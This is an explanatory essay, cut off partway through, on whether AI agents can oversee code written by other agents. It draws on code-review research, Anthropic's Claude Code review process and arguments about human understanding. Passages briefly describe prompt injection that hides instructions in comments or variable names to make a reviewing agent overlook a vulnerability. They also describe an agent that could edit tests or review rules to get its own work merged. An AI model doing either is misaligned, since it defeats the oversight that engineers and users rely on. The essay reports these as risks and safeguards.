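# Whether AI agents can oversee code written by other agents, and what that implies for automation

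## What code review is for and why AI agents put it in question

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. Software teams have done this in some form since the 1970s, alongside testing, to catch mistakes and to keep programmers informed about each other's work. For most of that time, both the author and the reviewer were people. AI systems now write much of the code at the leading AI companies and a growing share elsewhere, and other AI systems increasingly review it.

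Programmers and researchers disagree about how much of the supervision of code AI systems can take over. Some think they can take over all of it, and that if they can do so for software, they can do it for most other intellectual work. Others think people must keep understanding the code, because otherwise nobody will be able to design a large system or supervise the machines that build it. To follow the dispute, one needs to know what reviewers do, which is much more than look for bugs.

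### How a change reaches users

A large program consists of thousands of files that many programmers edit at the same time. To avoid breaking each other's work, each edits a private copy. When a change is ready, its author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. The pull request describes the change and shows every line added or removed.

A server then builds the program and runs the automated tests, which are small programs that each check one behaviour, such as whether the total is right when the shopping basket is empty. A failed test normally blocks the change. A reviewer reads the altered lines, comments on them, and either asks for revisions or approves. After approval, the author merges the change into the shared code. Release to users comes later, often in stages. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026)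 describes how engineers at Meta roll out new versions gradually and watch the logs so that they can withdraw a bad one quickly.

If a merged change causes trouble, engineers can revert it, which restores the earlier code. Reverts leave a record, so companies often use the share of changes reverted to measure the mistakes that review let through. The measure is rough because it misses faults that nobody notices and faults that engineers fix with a further change instead of a revert.

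### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal review dates from 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the procedure he had used at IBM. Four people took part: the program's designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator who ideally came from an unrelated project. After an overview of the design, each studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them, usually the coder, explained the logic branch by branch while everyone looked for errors. The coder fixed what they found, and the moderator checked the fixes. Fagan limited sessions to two hours because people found fewer errors after that. A whole inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours.

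He justified the expense by estimating that late repairs cost 10 to 100 times as much as early ones. In one example, inspections of a 4,439-statement program at the insurer Aetna caught 82% of all errors found by the end of its first six months of use. That rate comes from one small program, and the total excludes errors that nobody ever found.

Fagan defined an error as anything that makes the program malfunction or depart from its specification, the prior statement of what the software should do. He limited the inspection meeting to finding errors and barred inspectors from discussing better designs there.

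*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline of the inspection meeting to studies in the 1990s. Lawrence Votta found that inspectors spotted most defects while preparing alone, the opposite of what Fagan had observed, and a later experiment found no significant difference in defect detection between groups that met and groups that did not. Meanwhile, contributors to open-source projects such as Linux, who lived all over the world, were reviewing each other's code by email. Google built a web tool for review in 2006, and GitHub, launched in 2008, made the pull request the common form of review. Many companies then began requiring changes to pass automated tests. The 1976 procedure has been reduced to a colleague reading a change on a screen when time allows, usually within a day or so.

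### What people get out of review

In the best-known study of this lighter practice, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Asked for their main reason to review, 44% of the programmers named finding defects, and 39% named improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as readability and keeping to the team's standards. Fewer put knowledge transfer (8%) or keeping the team aware of changes (9%) first, but nearly everyone interviewed brought up learning unprompted.

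The comments did not match these priorities. Improvements to style and structure made up 29% of them, and defects only 14%. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and six concerned higher-level problems. Bacchelli and Bird attributed this to reviewers often not understanding the change well enough to say anything deeper. The second-largest group of comments was questions and answers about the purpose of a change, and 91% of the programmers said they took longer to review unfamiliar files.

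*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, reports that about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, and even fewer to one serious enough to hold up the change. At least half of the comments were about maintainability. Programmers spent around six hours a week on reviews, and the median change waited about 24 hours for its approvals.

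The title claims more than the figures support. A blog post in reply, Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, points out that the percentage of comments that concern defects is not the percentage of defects that reviewers catch. Reviewers who comment often on naming and layout will have a low percentage of defect comments even if they catch many bugs. If each review drew four comments, and defect comments fell among them at random, nearly half of all reviews would still flag at least one possible defect. Neither Microsoft study counted the defects that got past reviewers, so neither can show how much reviewers miss. The two studies do show that reviewers catch mostly shallow faults, that they do better on code they know, and that much of what they gain from review is unrelated to finding bugs.

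### When the author is an agent

A coding agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, including code) that works in a loop. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) defines it as a model that can read and edit files, run commands and tests, look at the results, and try again until it reaches its goal or a stopping condition. The loop distinguishes agents from earlier tools. An autocomplete tool proposes a line and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent can take a description of a bug and return a finished pull request.

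The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro sorts the ways of working with AI coding tools into six levels, numbered zero to five and modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises them.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, accepting or pasting in suggestions |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them in full |
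| 2 | Junior developer | Works in tandem with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Leaves most of the writing to AI and reviews full-time |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, like a manager |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications; nobody reads the code |

The last name comes from a robot factory that runs with the lights off. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, had met one team working this way, later identified as a group at the company StrongDM. Its members never looked at the code. They designed a process in which their agents put much of their effort into tests, simulations and demonstrations meant to prove that the software worked.

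The important break in the scale comes after level 3. Up to that point, a person reads what the machine writes, so the more it writes, the more the person has to read.

### More changes than people can read

The size of the increase is clearest at companies that have published counts. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and gives its rate as of September as over 30,000. But *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), describing the company's own chart, puts the rate at about 17,000 a day early in September, with a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The early-September rate is roughly seven times the May average, and the peak is about twelve times. Anthropic also moved to a new review system during the summer, and a "change" in the new system may not be the same size as a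 pull request in the old one. Even so, the chart starts the year at around 1,000 on a weekday, and no plausible change of unit accounts for all of the growth since then.

Meta's figures measure the load on reviewers better because they include the size of changes. Adams and colleagues report that, over a year, the number of significant lines in each change that a person merged rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer was submitting about three times as many lines as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

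Smaller firms also have more code to review. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the monitoring software company Honeycomb, describes the company's merges on the busiest weekdays roughly doubling. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites an analysis by DX, a firm that studies developer productivity, which found that the median pull request grew by 64%.

Reviewers have no matching way to speed up. According to research cited by Entropic Thoughts, a person finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing in a day, if they read fewer than about 50 lines per ten minutes, or 300 lines in the hour. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the proportion of useful review comments declined noticeably once a change touched 20 or more files. Programmers also don't want to spend more of their week on review. Houck's earlier research found that they would ideally spend about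 7% of their time on it, or under three hours a week, which is less than half of what Microsoft's programmers were spending before agents existed.

When agents write code faster than people can read it, a company can slow the agents down, let people approve changes they have barely read, or have machines do some of the reading. Anthropic's Claude Code team has chosen the third option. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of that product's code and that agents do most of the reading. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Monperrus goes further and argues that compulsory human review should end.

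### Three jobs under one name

Whether AI agents can safely oversee code written by other agents depends on what you think a reviewer is for. Overseeing code involves three separate jobs, and an agent might be good at one and unfit for another.

One purpose of code review is to find defects, which is what Fagan designed his inspections to do. This assumes that someone has already decided what the program should do. The most limited form of agent review only looks for defects. For example, in Anthropic's *Code Review*, a service for customers, several agents examine a pull request against the rest of the codebase and comment on the lines where they see a problem. They neither approve nor block the change.

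A reviewer may also have to judge whether a change is wanted. A new feature can work perfectly and still duplicate an existing one, commit the company to supporting something few customers will use, or make next year's plans harder to carry out. Czerwonka and colleagues note that open-source projects use pull requests to agree on whether a change belongs in the code. Tests are of limited help because they record decisions someone has already made about how the program should behave. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a guide for companies adopting its tools, has agents make the review passes and a person consider whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

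Reviewers also have authority, meaning both the power to stop a change and the duty to answer for it if it does harm. The guide requires approval from a code owner, a person responsible for that part of the program. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, lets its reviewing agents approve clean changes and block merges when they find serious faults. But an agent can have the power to block a change without having the duty to answer for it. If an agent at Cloudflare approves a change that takes customers' sites offline, the customers will hold Cloudflare responsible, and its managers will want to know which of their staff were in charge of the system. Houck reports that developers do not want AI to take final accountability for code, which is evidence about what they would accept, not about how well an agent would decide.

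Much of the disagreement about agent review comes from people expecting review to do different jobs. An experiment that counts the bugs an agent finds bears directly on defects, only weakly on whether anyone wanted the change, and hardly at all on who should answer for it. Wang counts knowledge transfer, which spreads an understanding of the code through a team, as one of the two purposes of review. It is not oversight in itself, but people who have stopped reading code may lose the understanding they would need to judge a change or to use their authority over it sensibly. Whether they need to read code to keep that understanding is disputed.

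The first question is whether AI agents can do these jobs for code well enough that people can stop doing them. The second is whether, if they can, that would show that agents can also do most other cognitive work. A yes to the first does not settle the second, because people can run a program to see what it does, test it thousands of times at little cost, and often restore the previous version when it fails. Few of these things are true of a diagnosis, a merger or a court judgment.

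## The case that agents can review each other's code

Monperrus, who studies software engineering at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued in June 2026 that agents should approve most code changes and that companies should stop requiring a colleague to read them first. He drew on other people's findings and ran no new experiment. That summer, the team behind Claude Code was handing most of its code review to agents, and in October it described its process and some results.

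### The argument against compulsory human review

Monperrus claims that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost and in greater volume than people. He takes the goals from Bacchelli and Bird's study at Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. He argues that people notice surface defects but often miss deep ones. A person typically reads only the changed lines, while an agent can read the whole file, all the tests, the history of each function and the documentation. An agent can also write a fix and run the tests itself, where a person would leave a comment and wait for the author. Agents can enforce standards that older formatting tools could not check, such as consistent naming. To spread knowledge, they can explain each change and update the documentation when the change merges.

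Much of Monperrus's evidence that agents are capable comes from SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes make the project's tests pass. An early system using GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the tasks, and Monperrus puts the best recent agents above 80%. But these scores measure how well agents repair bugs that have already been reported, while a reviewer has to work out whether there is a bug at all. For review itself, he relies on a 2022 model called CodeReviewer and a 2023 evaluation of automated review in industry. Both are older than the agents he wants companies to trust, so they probably understate what those agents can do, but they cannot show that human reviewers have become redundant.

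The claim about "every" goal is also too strong on his own account. He gives no separate argument for team awareness, and he concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations through which people pick up unwritten knowledge, though he suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it. Osmani (2026), who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, broadly favours agent review. But in *The Code Nobody Reads* he points out that few of the review comments in the same Microsoft study concerned defects, so a machine that finds bugs replaces only part of what reviewers did.

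Monperrus's second claim is that requiring a person to approve an agent's code, the arrangement most companies try first, is a dead end. A model can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing subtle errors that are hard for a person to find by reading. Careful reading takes so much effort that people approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass, which leaves the company with a record of a check that nobody really did. The arrangement also fails to scale, because faster agents produce more changes to review and leave less time for each one.

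The figures from Meta and other companies support him on the queue. His evidence for the empty approvals is weaker, because the 2015 paper he cites, by Czerwonka and colleagues, described people reviewing other people's code. More recent support comes from *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of its reviewing product. It reports that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that customers said many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic was selling a remedy, but the complaint is easy to believe. Poor human review still doesn't show that agents review well, because that depends on how many defects they find.

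His third claim is that compulsory human review is no longer worth the time it takes. According to research he cites, developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. As agents catch more defects, fewer are left that only a person would catch, but human review takes as much time as before.

Monperrus's reasoning is easier to test as a formula, though he does not give one. Let *p* be the chance that a human reviewer catches a serious defect the agent missed, *L* the loss if that defect reaches users, and *C* the cost of the human review. On defects alone, the review pays for itself when *p × L* is greater than *C*. If a review costs $100 and a typical serious defect costs $10,000, the review breaks even when the person catches one extra defect in every 100 changes. If the defect would cost $1 million, one in 10,000 is enough. Better agents lower *p*, as he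 argues, but he estimates neither *p* nor *L*. *L* is far larger for a payment system than for a help page, so human review could easily be worth its cost for the payment system but not for the help page.

He also makes agent reviews sound somewhat better than they are by calling them instantaneous and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result. Osmani says nobody can certify coding agents the way engineers certified older code generators because the models do not reliably give the same answer twice. A thorough agent review is not nearly free, either. In March, Anthropic put the average cost of one at $15 to $25. At $100 an hour, that would buy nine to fifteen minutes of a programmer's time, which is cheap compared with a careful reading of a large change but not compared with a glance at a small one.

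Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture (how a system is divided into parts and how those parts depend on each other), regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. He considers an agent's approval sufficient for small features, bug fixes, updates to third-party code, and reorganizing existing code. Developers would spend their time writing precise requirements, directing agents, and stepping in when an agent reports that it is unsure.

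### Five objections and his replies

The most basic objection is that models miss things. A model may approve a change where an unsure person would usually say so. Monperrus would have several independent agents, perhaps using different models, review each change and require them to agree. He would also train reviewing agents to abstain when they don't know and to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right. His scheme depends on that training because an agent's report of its own uncertainty is one of the two things that bring in a person. If an agent is confident but wrong about a change that looks routine, no person is asked to review it.

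Niko Matsakis, a longtime developer of the Rust programming language, has tried a way to limit the damage from such approvals. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, has the agent write an evidence file whenever it makes a judgment that no program can check, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that a requirement is met. The file lists what the agent looked at and explains its reasoning. An automated check blocks the change if the file is missing or if anything it lists has since been altered, in which case the agent must reconsider its judgment. The check does not test whether the reasoning is sound, but a later and better agent can review it and may find a mistake months after it was approved. This helps with software that stays in use for years, but does little to prevent harm from faults that take effect immediately.

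A second objection is that models from the same family may miss the same problems, especially in security, when one reviews code the other wrote. Monperrus replies that companies should use models specialised in security to review that aspect of the code. For ordinary logic errors, he suggests only mixing models.

Monperrus concedes most on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in material it will read. Someone could submit a change with an instruction to ignore a vulnerability hidden in a comment, or even in a variable name. Human reviewers are not open to this attack, and Monperrus accepts that no defence fully solves it and tells companies to plan for it. He also expects agents to relieve open-source volunteers who take weeks to get to a contribution, but prompt injection is a problem there because open-source projects accept code from strangers.

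The last two objections concern judgment. An agent may not understand the architecture well enough to notice when a change duplicates something the system already has or makes a later extension impossible. It also may not see that a change to data collection would violate what users reasonably expect, and if it approves the change, no named person has made the decision. Monperrus argues that reviewers of pull requests rarely caught such things anyway, so teams should deal with architecture in design documents and separate design reviews, and with ethics when they set requirements and when they monitor the released product.

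He is probably right that the pull request was a poor place for either job. But the reply moves the human judgment elsewhere and doesn't show that agents can supply it. His title is broader than the proposal he defends, which is that a routine change should not have to wait for a person before it merges.

### How a change gets through at Claude Code

Wang, Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt describe a working process close to that proposal. Suppose an engineer on the team asks Claude to make the desktop app remember its window size.

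Claude writes the code and then has to show that it works before anyone else looks. It runs the tests, the build and a linter, which flags suspicious or badly formatted code. It might also take a screenshot to compare with the design. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) describes end-to-end tests, which go through the program as a user would, as the most useful. If an app is supposed to remember its window size, such a test would resize the window, close the app, reopen it and measure the window. A narrower test that only checked whether the app saved the size to a file could pass even if the app never read the file back.

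A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. This presumably makes it less likely to accept the first agent's assumptions. Anthropic has some evidence that a separate checker helps. Osmani reports that in Anthropic's internal tests of a related task, generating structured files, adding a grader with a written list of criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point gain was the best result on that task, not an average gain on code.

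Next, at the pull request stage, a server runs the required tests on each operating system while several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents, called verifiers, vote on each suspected bug, and only findings that pass the vote appear on the pull request, ranked by severity. The vote filters out false alarms, which would waste the time the process is meant to save, but it can't catch a bug that none of the first agents noticed. A separate review checks for security problems, and an open finding from either review blocks the merge.

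A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, then decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. A change that makes a window remember its size would probably rank as low risk. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the programmer who blogs as paddo (2026) writes that some files always need a person's approval, including those that handle billing, the auto-updater and the configuration of the automated checks, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Requiring a person for these files is sensible because a fault in any of the three could be unusually hard to contain. A broken auto-updater might be unable to deliver its own repair, and an agent that could edit the checks could weaken the tests it has to pass.

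Once approved, the change joins a merge queue, where a server repeats the checks on the latest version of the shared code with the change applied, because two changes that work separately can fail together. The new feature then usually sits behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn it on or off without releasing new software. Anthropic's employees use it first, followed by customers who have chosen the newest version and later by those on the stable one. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble, and can switch off the flag, repair the fault with another change, or revert the original change.

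The team discovered one weakness when a pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review and revision overnight, with the agents apparently never reaching a point where both were finished. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes another problem the team reported, in which a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Such work can turn up real faults, but it delays an author who didn't cause them.

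The team also tests the reviewer. It turns every past incident into a test case, and paddo reports that the team drops any new prompt, tool or model for the reviewer that doesn't raise the score. This gives the team evidence for choosing one reviewer over another. Because the test cases come from past incidents, the score offers less assurance about new kinds of failure. Every reviewer in the process is also a version of Claude, as paddo points out.

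### What the reviewer finds

Anthropic has sold a version of its reviewing agents as Code Review since March 2026, and runs the system on nearly all its own pull requests. After the company introduced it, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to figures that Osmani repeats, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

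The share of changes that get a real response rose from 16% to 54%, but the share of bugs caught is unknown because nobody knows how many bugs the other 46% contained. The error rate is harder to interpret. Engineers may mark a finding "incorrect" only when they feel strongly and ignore others they disagree with, which would make the true rate of bad findings higher. Still, engineers who kept getting bad findings would probably mark more of them "incorrect".

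Some of the bugs that agents catch are ones a hurried person would miss. Anthropic's announcement describes an authentication bug caught before the change merged and another bug in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. The TrueNAS bug was already in code that the pull request happened to touch, so Anthropic argues that a person scanning the changes would have had no particular reason to look for it.

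Anthropic estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website before they reached production. Osmani observes that most of these bugs had got past people who carefully reviewed the change, so catching a third would be an impressive addition to human review. The estimate is much weaker support for replacing human review, because it covers only bugs that people missed. Bugs that people caught never led to incidents, so the estimate doesn't show how many of those an agent would have missed.

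### More merges, and a smaller share reverted

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Wang and co-authors track how many people approve each change, how many comments people write and how long changes wait for them, and they want those numbers to fall. They use reverts and incidents as a guardrail, because a rise in either would mean the team had only moved the human work from reviewing to repairing.

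The share of changes that are reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, or 50. If merges exactly doubled by September and the share fell by 40%, to 3%, the team would have reverted 60 of 2,000 changes, a fifth more than in June. Both published figures are lower bounds ("more than"), so the actual number of reverts could have risen or fallen. If merges grew to 2.5 times the June level and the share fell by 40%, reverts would have risen by half. If merges grew to 2.1 times and the share fell by 55%, reverts would have dropped slightly. The share is the useful figure for an engineer deciding whether to trust a given change, but users are affected by the total.

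It is harder to tell what caused the improvement. The team compared itself with its own past and had no control group of similar changes that went through the old process over the same months. Anything else that changed between June and September could therefore explain some of the result. For example, the model writing the code may have got better, or the team may have put more features behind flags and switched them off when they failed, which would not be recorded as a revert.

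The mix of changes may also have shifted, and that alone could produce the whole effect. If the team makes the same 1,000 changes with 50 reverts, plus 1,000 trivial ones, such as corrections to help text, and reverts 1% of those, it has reverted 60 of 2,000 changes. The share of changes reverted falls from 5% to 3%, a 40% drop, although neither the code nor the review has improved.

To separate these explanations, the team could send a random half of its low-risk changes to a human reviewer as well as to the agents, and compare the number of incidents in each half. Without such a trial, the figures show only that a skilled team roughly doubled its output and had to undo a smaller share of its changes while agents did most of the reading. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that code quality must collapse when people stop reading every line. But the result came from the whole process,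 including the tests, the human approvals on risky changes and the quick rollback, so it cannot show how well agent review would work by itself.

### An owner for every change

Two years before *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani advised programmers to review every line that an AI wrote. He now thinks every change needs some review, though not necessarily a careful human reading, and a person who owns the decision to ship it. He was responding partly to Thorsten Ball, who builds coding agents and had put "code review will die" at the top of a list of predictions. Osmani expects line-by-line reading to disappear for a lot of code, but he expects that someone will still decide what ships and answer for it.

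In his view, how soon a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Both are relatively easy for Claude Code, because agents can run the program and look at it, and the team can turn off a feature with a flag. A change that deletes customers' records is hard to undo, however good its tests are. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, had already warned against general advice, since a side project with a dozen users has almost nothing in common with a ten-year-old system that a business depends on.

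In *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) proposes that owners who don't read the code should instead review evidence: test results, comparisons with the old version, and recordings of the program running. He also recommends that teams turn each agent mistake into a test or a rule so that it doesn't recur. Osmani admits that he is not neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code. He says he builds it because he believes in it, which may well be true but doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

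In March, Code Review still left approval to people. Eight months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced Claude Approvals, an agent that can approve routine changes by itself if a team's written policy allows it. A companion agent, PR Steward, repairs failed checks and responds to reviewers' comments but does not approve or merge. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) follows one change through the new system. A customer had misread a page of Anthropic's documentation, a product manager asked Claude about it, and Claude opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found no blocking problems, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals approved the change, and it merged that evening.

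That is about as safe as a change can be, and the process still included a reviewer's sign-off. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode so they can compare its decisions with their own. Others have gone further. Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a client's team on which an AI tool's approval is now all a change needs to merge. The group at StrongDM has stopped reading code altogether.

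Under a policy like the one Claude Approvals applies, people decide in advance which kinds of change need a person, and the agent applies that decision to each case. The quality of oversight then depends heavily on the policy and on who can change it. Osmani (2026) notes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the command that sends a change through review will not commit edits to the files that hold an agent's instructions or the review rules. A person has to commit those separately. Without a barrier like this, an agent could relax the review rules to get its own work merged.

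### Ignorance as leverage

Even a well-run process of this kind leaves people understanding less of their own software. Programmers call the gap between how a system works and what its team understands of it "cognitive debt", usually as a complaint. Vivek Haldar's *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* argues that the debt can be worth taking on. Haldar starts from the fact that people often borrow on purpose. A family takes out a mortgage to live in a house decades before it could pay cash, and a startup writes messy code to find out whether anyone wants its product before the money runs out. Financiers call this leverage, and it multiplies both gains and losses.

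He also denies that complete understanding was ever the standard. Someone who writes an app does not keep in mind the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), the operating system or the physics of the processor. In his account, abstraction lets a programmer rely on a layer to behave in a known way, forget its details and think about the layer above. The sensible aim is to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand, and agents may be moving that layer up from code to specifications.

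The comparison with compilers is the weakest part of the argument, and Haldar says so. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because compilers are extremely reliable. Agents still make mistakes, and for most software a team cannot discard the code and confidently regenerate it from the specification. He thinks teams can already do this for some classes of app.

The comparison with borrowing is also imperfect. Unlike a family with a mortgage, which knows what it owes and when payments are due, a team that has stopped reading its code may learn how much of it they don't understand only when something breaks and nobody can explain why. Haldar's advice to know what risk one is taking is sound but hard to follow, because the team would have to estimate how much it doesn't know.

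Haldar is more persuasive about the middle ground, where agents do the work and people watch for errors. He relies on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *The Ironies of Automation*, about operators of industrial plants. Automation took over the easy, regular work and left people to step in during rare emergencies, without the practice that would have prepared them. Haldar thinks imperfect coding agents put programmers in the same position, and that people make terrible monitors.

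This supports Monperrus's argument against compulsory human review, since a person who approves agent-written code all day is that kind of monitor. But it also raises a problem for his alternative, in which agents handle routine changes and people review the dangerous and unusual ones. The engineers judging the hardest changes would no longer get practice from reviewing routine ones.

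## The case that people must still understand the code

Some programmers think people should still understand code even if agents become much better reviewers. Their reasons vary, and loss of practice is only one of them. A few depend on mistakes that agents make today, but others would apply even to an agent that made no mistakes.

### A program as a theory in someone's head

The oldest argument, from Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), predates coding agents by four decades. Naur argued that programmers mainly produce knowledge in their own heads, and that the code and its documentation are by-products. He called this knowledge a "theory", in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, a person must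 know that force equals mass times acceleration, but must also see how this law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise new cases where it applies.

Someone who has the theory of a payroll program, for example, can say which of the company's pay rules each part handles and why the programmers wrote it that way. If the company starts paying some staff by the hour, that person can see where the change belongs. Naur was especially interested in this last ability, because programmers can usually make a change in many ways that work, but only some suit the design.

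He based this on cases he knew from experience or had heard about at first hand. In one, a group had written a compiler that worked well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The original programmers saw the problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it ineffective.

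Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may run for years and give useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can learn the theory by working alongside people who already have it, but Naur held that nobody can rebuild it from documentation alone. He advised letting the new team solve the original problem from scratch.

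The compiler case is weaker evidence against agents than against people, because the second group overlooked facilities that the documentation described, and an agent can reread the relevant documentation before every change. Naur argued more generally that having a theory means recognising similarities, as people recognise faces or tunes, and that nobody can write down the criteria. But software now recognises faces well without written criteria, because it learned from examples, as language models do. So a machine might hold a theory even if no list of rules can. An agent that could explain a program, justify its design and fit new changes into it would have the theory by Ryle's standard.

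Current agents have trouble keeping a theory of the program. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, notes that a model does not learn during a coding session, and that any continuity comes from text the tool feeds back to it. On Naur's view, the programmer must then hold the whole theory. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), however, researchers recorded a model's internal activity at each step as it edited code, and trained simple classifiers to predict properties of the program from that activity. The classifiers could recover properties of the current program and of later versions that the agent had not yet written. An agent therefore seems to form some model of the program while it works, but that is much less than knowing why the program is the way it is.

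Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, argues against Naur that because agents remember nothing between sessions, the theory has to exist outside their minds, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect, run and test it. But this need doesn't show that code can hold the theory. Monperrus accepts that nobody can execute a goal or the reason behind a choice. Programmers can record these in comments, but no test will detect when a comment stops being true. Burke is drawn to Donald Knuth's older idea that well-written prose beside the code can convey a theory. Burke has built a programming language around this idea but hasn't yet tested whether agents do better work in it.

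A better reply draws on Naur's own advice to start again. If agents can easily rebuild a program, its death matters less. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that Claude Code built a coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that the new agent then correctly implemented the same specification from scratch. But a program specified in 926 words is very different from a bank's payment system, where other software may rely on behaviour that nobody ever specified.

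### Understanding in order to contribute

Naur wanted programmers to be able to change a program well. Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, gave a different reason for understanding code in a conference talk in July 2026. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) distinguishes understanding code to verify it from understanding it to participate. Verification checks whether a change matches the specification, and Litt expects and welcomes agents doing more of it. Participation matters because a project takes many rounds of work, and what a person learns in one round shapes what they think of asking for in the next.

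One of his examples is a game for drawing Zen gardens, in which an agent changed the view from overhead to a slanted one that looks three-dimensional. Someone who knows that the program now keeps track of which objects are in front of others might think of letting players hide things behind the rocks. That idea is less likely to occur to a person who has only seen the screen, and they won't know whether it is a small change or a large one.

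Willison (2026) took up Litt's phrase "understand to participate" the next day. In February, Willison (2026) had described the same loss in his own work. He had been asking agents for entire features without reviewing how they built them. The features worked surprisingly well, but he lost his mental model of the projects and eventually could not decide confidently how to develop them further. This is one programmer's experience, but his complaint is significant because it was not about the quality of the code.

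Litt has found that it is easy to read an agent's explanation of code without learning much, which weakens the reply that people can ask an agent to explain any part of a program when they need to. He has agents explain each change to him in a short illustrated lesson that covers the background first and the code last. According to AI Engineer's *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, the conference's write-up of the talk, he once sent a colleague a change he believed he understood and then could not answer a basic question about it. Now five questions follow each lesson, and he does not send the code to anyone until he can answer them.

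In another case, an agent wrote a script to move Litt's website to a new framework. The script seemed to work, but reading it gave him no feel for what it did. He asked for something like a video game in which he performed the move himself, one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. Agents can evidently teach people a great deal about code, but people still have to spend the time, and an explanation on demand helps only with questions they have already thought to ask. Litt is concerned with which questions and ideas occur to them at all.

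Litt says better agents can't "wash away" the need for understanding if people want to be active participants. His argument also shows that software would suffer without human participation, but only as long as people have ideas that agents lack. If agents came to propose next steps as good as anyone's, a company would not need its programmers' ideas to make a good product. People might still want a part in making it, and they would still have to understand it to take part, however good the agents were.

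### Losing the ability to steer

A whole team can stop understanding its own code, as Willison did. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, did much to popularise the term "cognitive debt" for this loss of understanding. In *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, Storey (2026) applies the term to lost knowledge of how a system works, why it works and how it can change.

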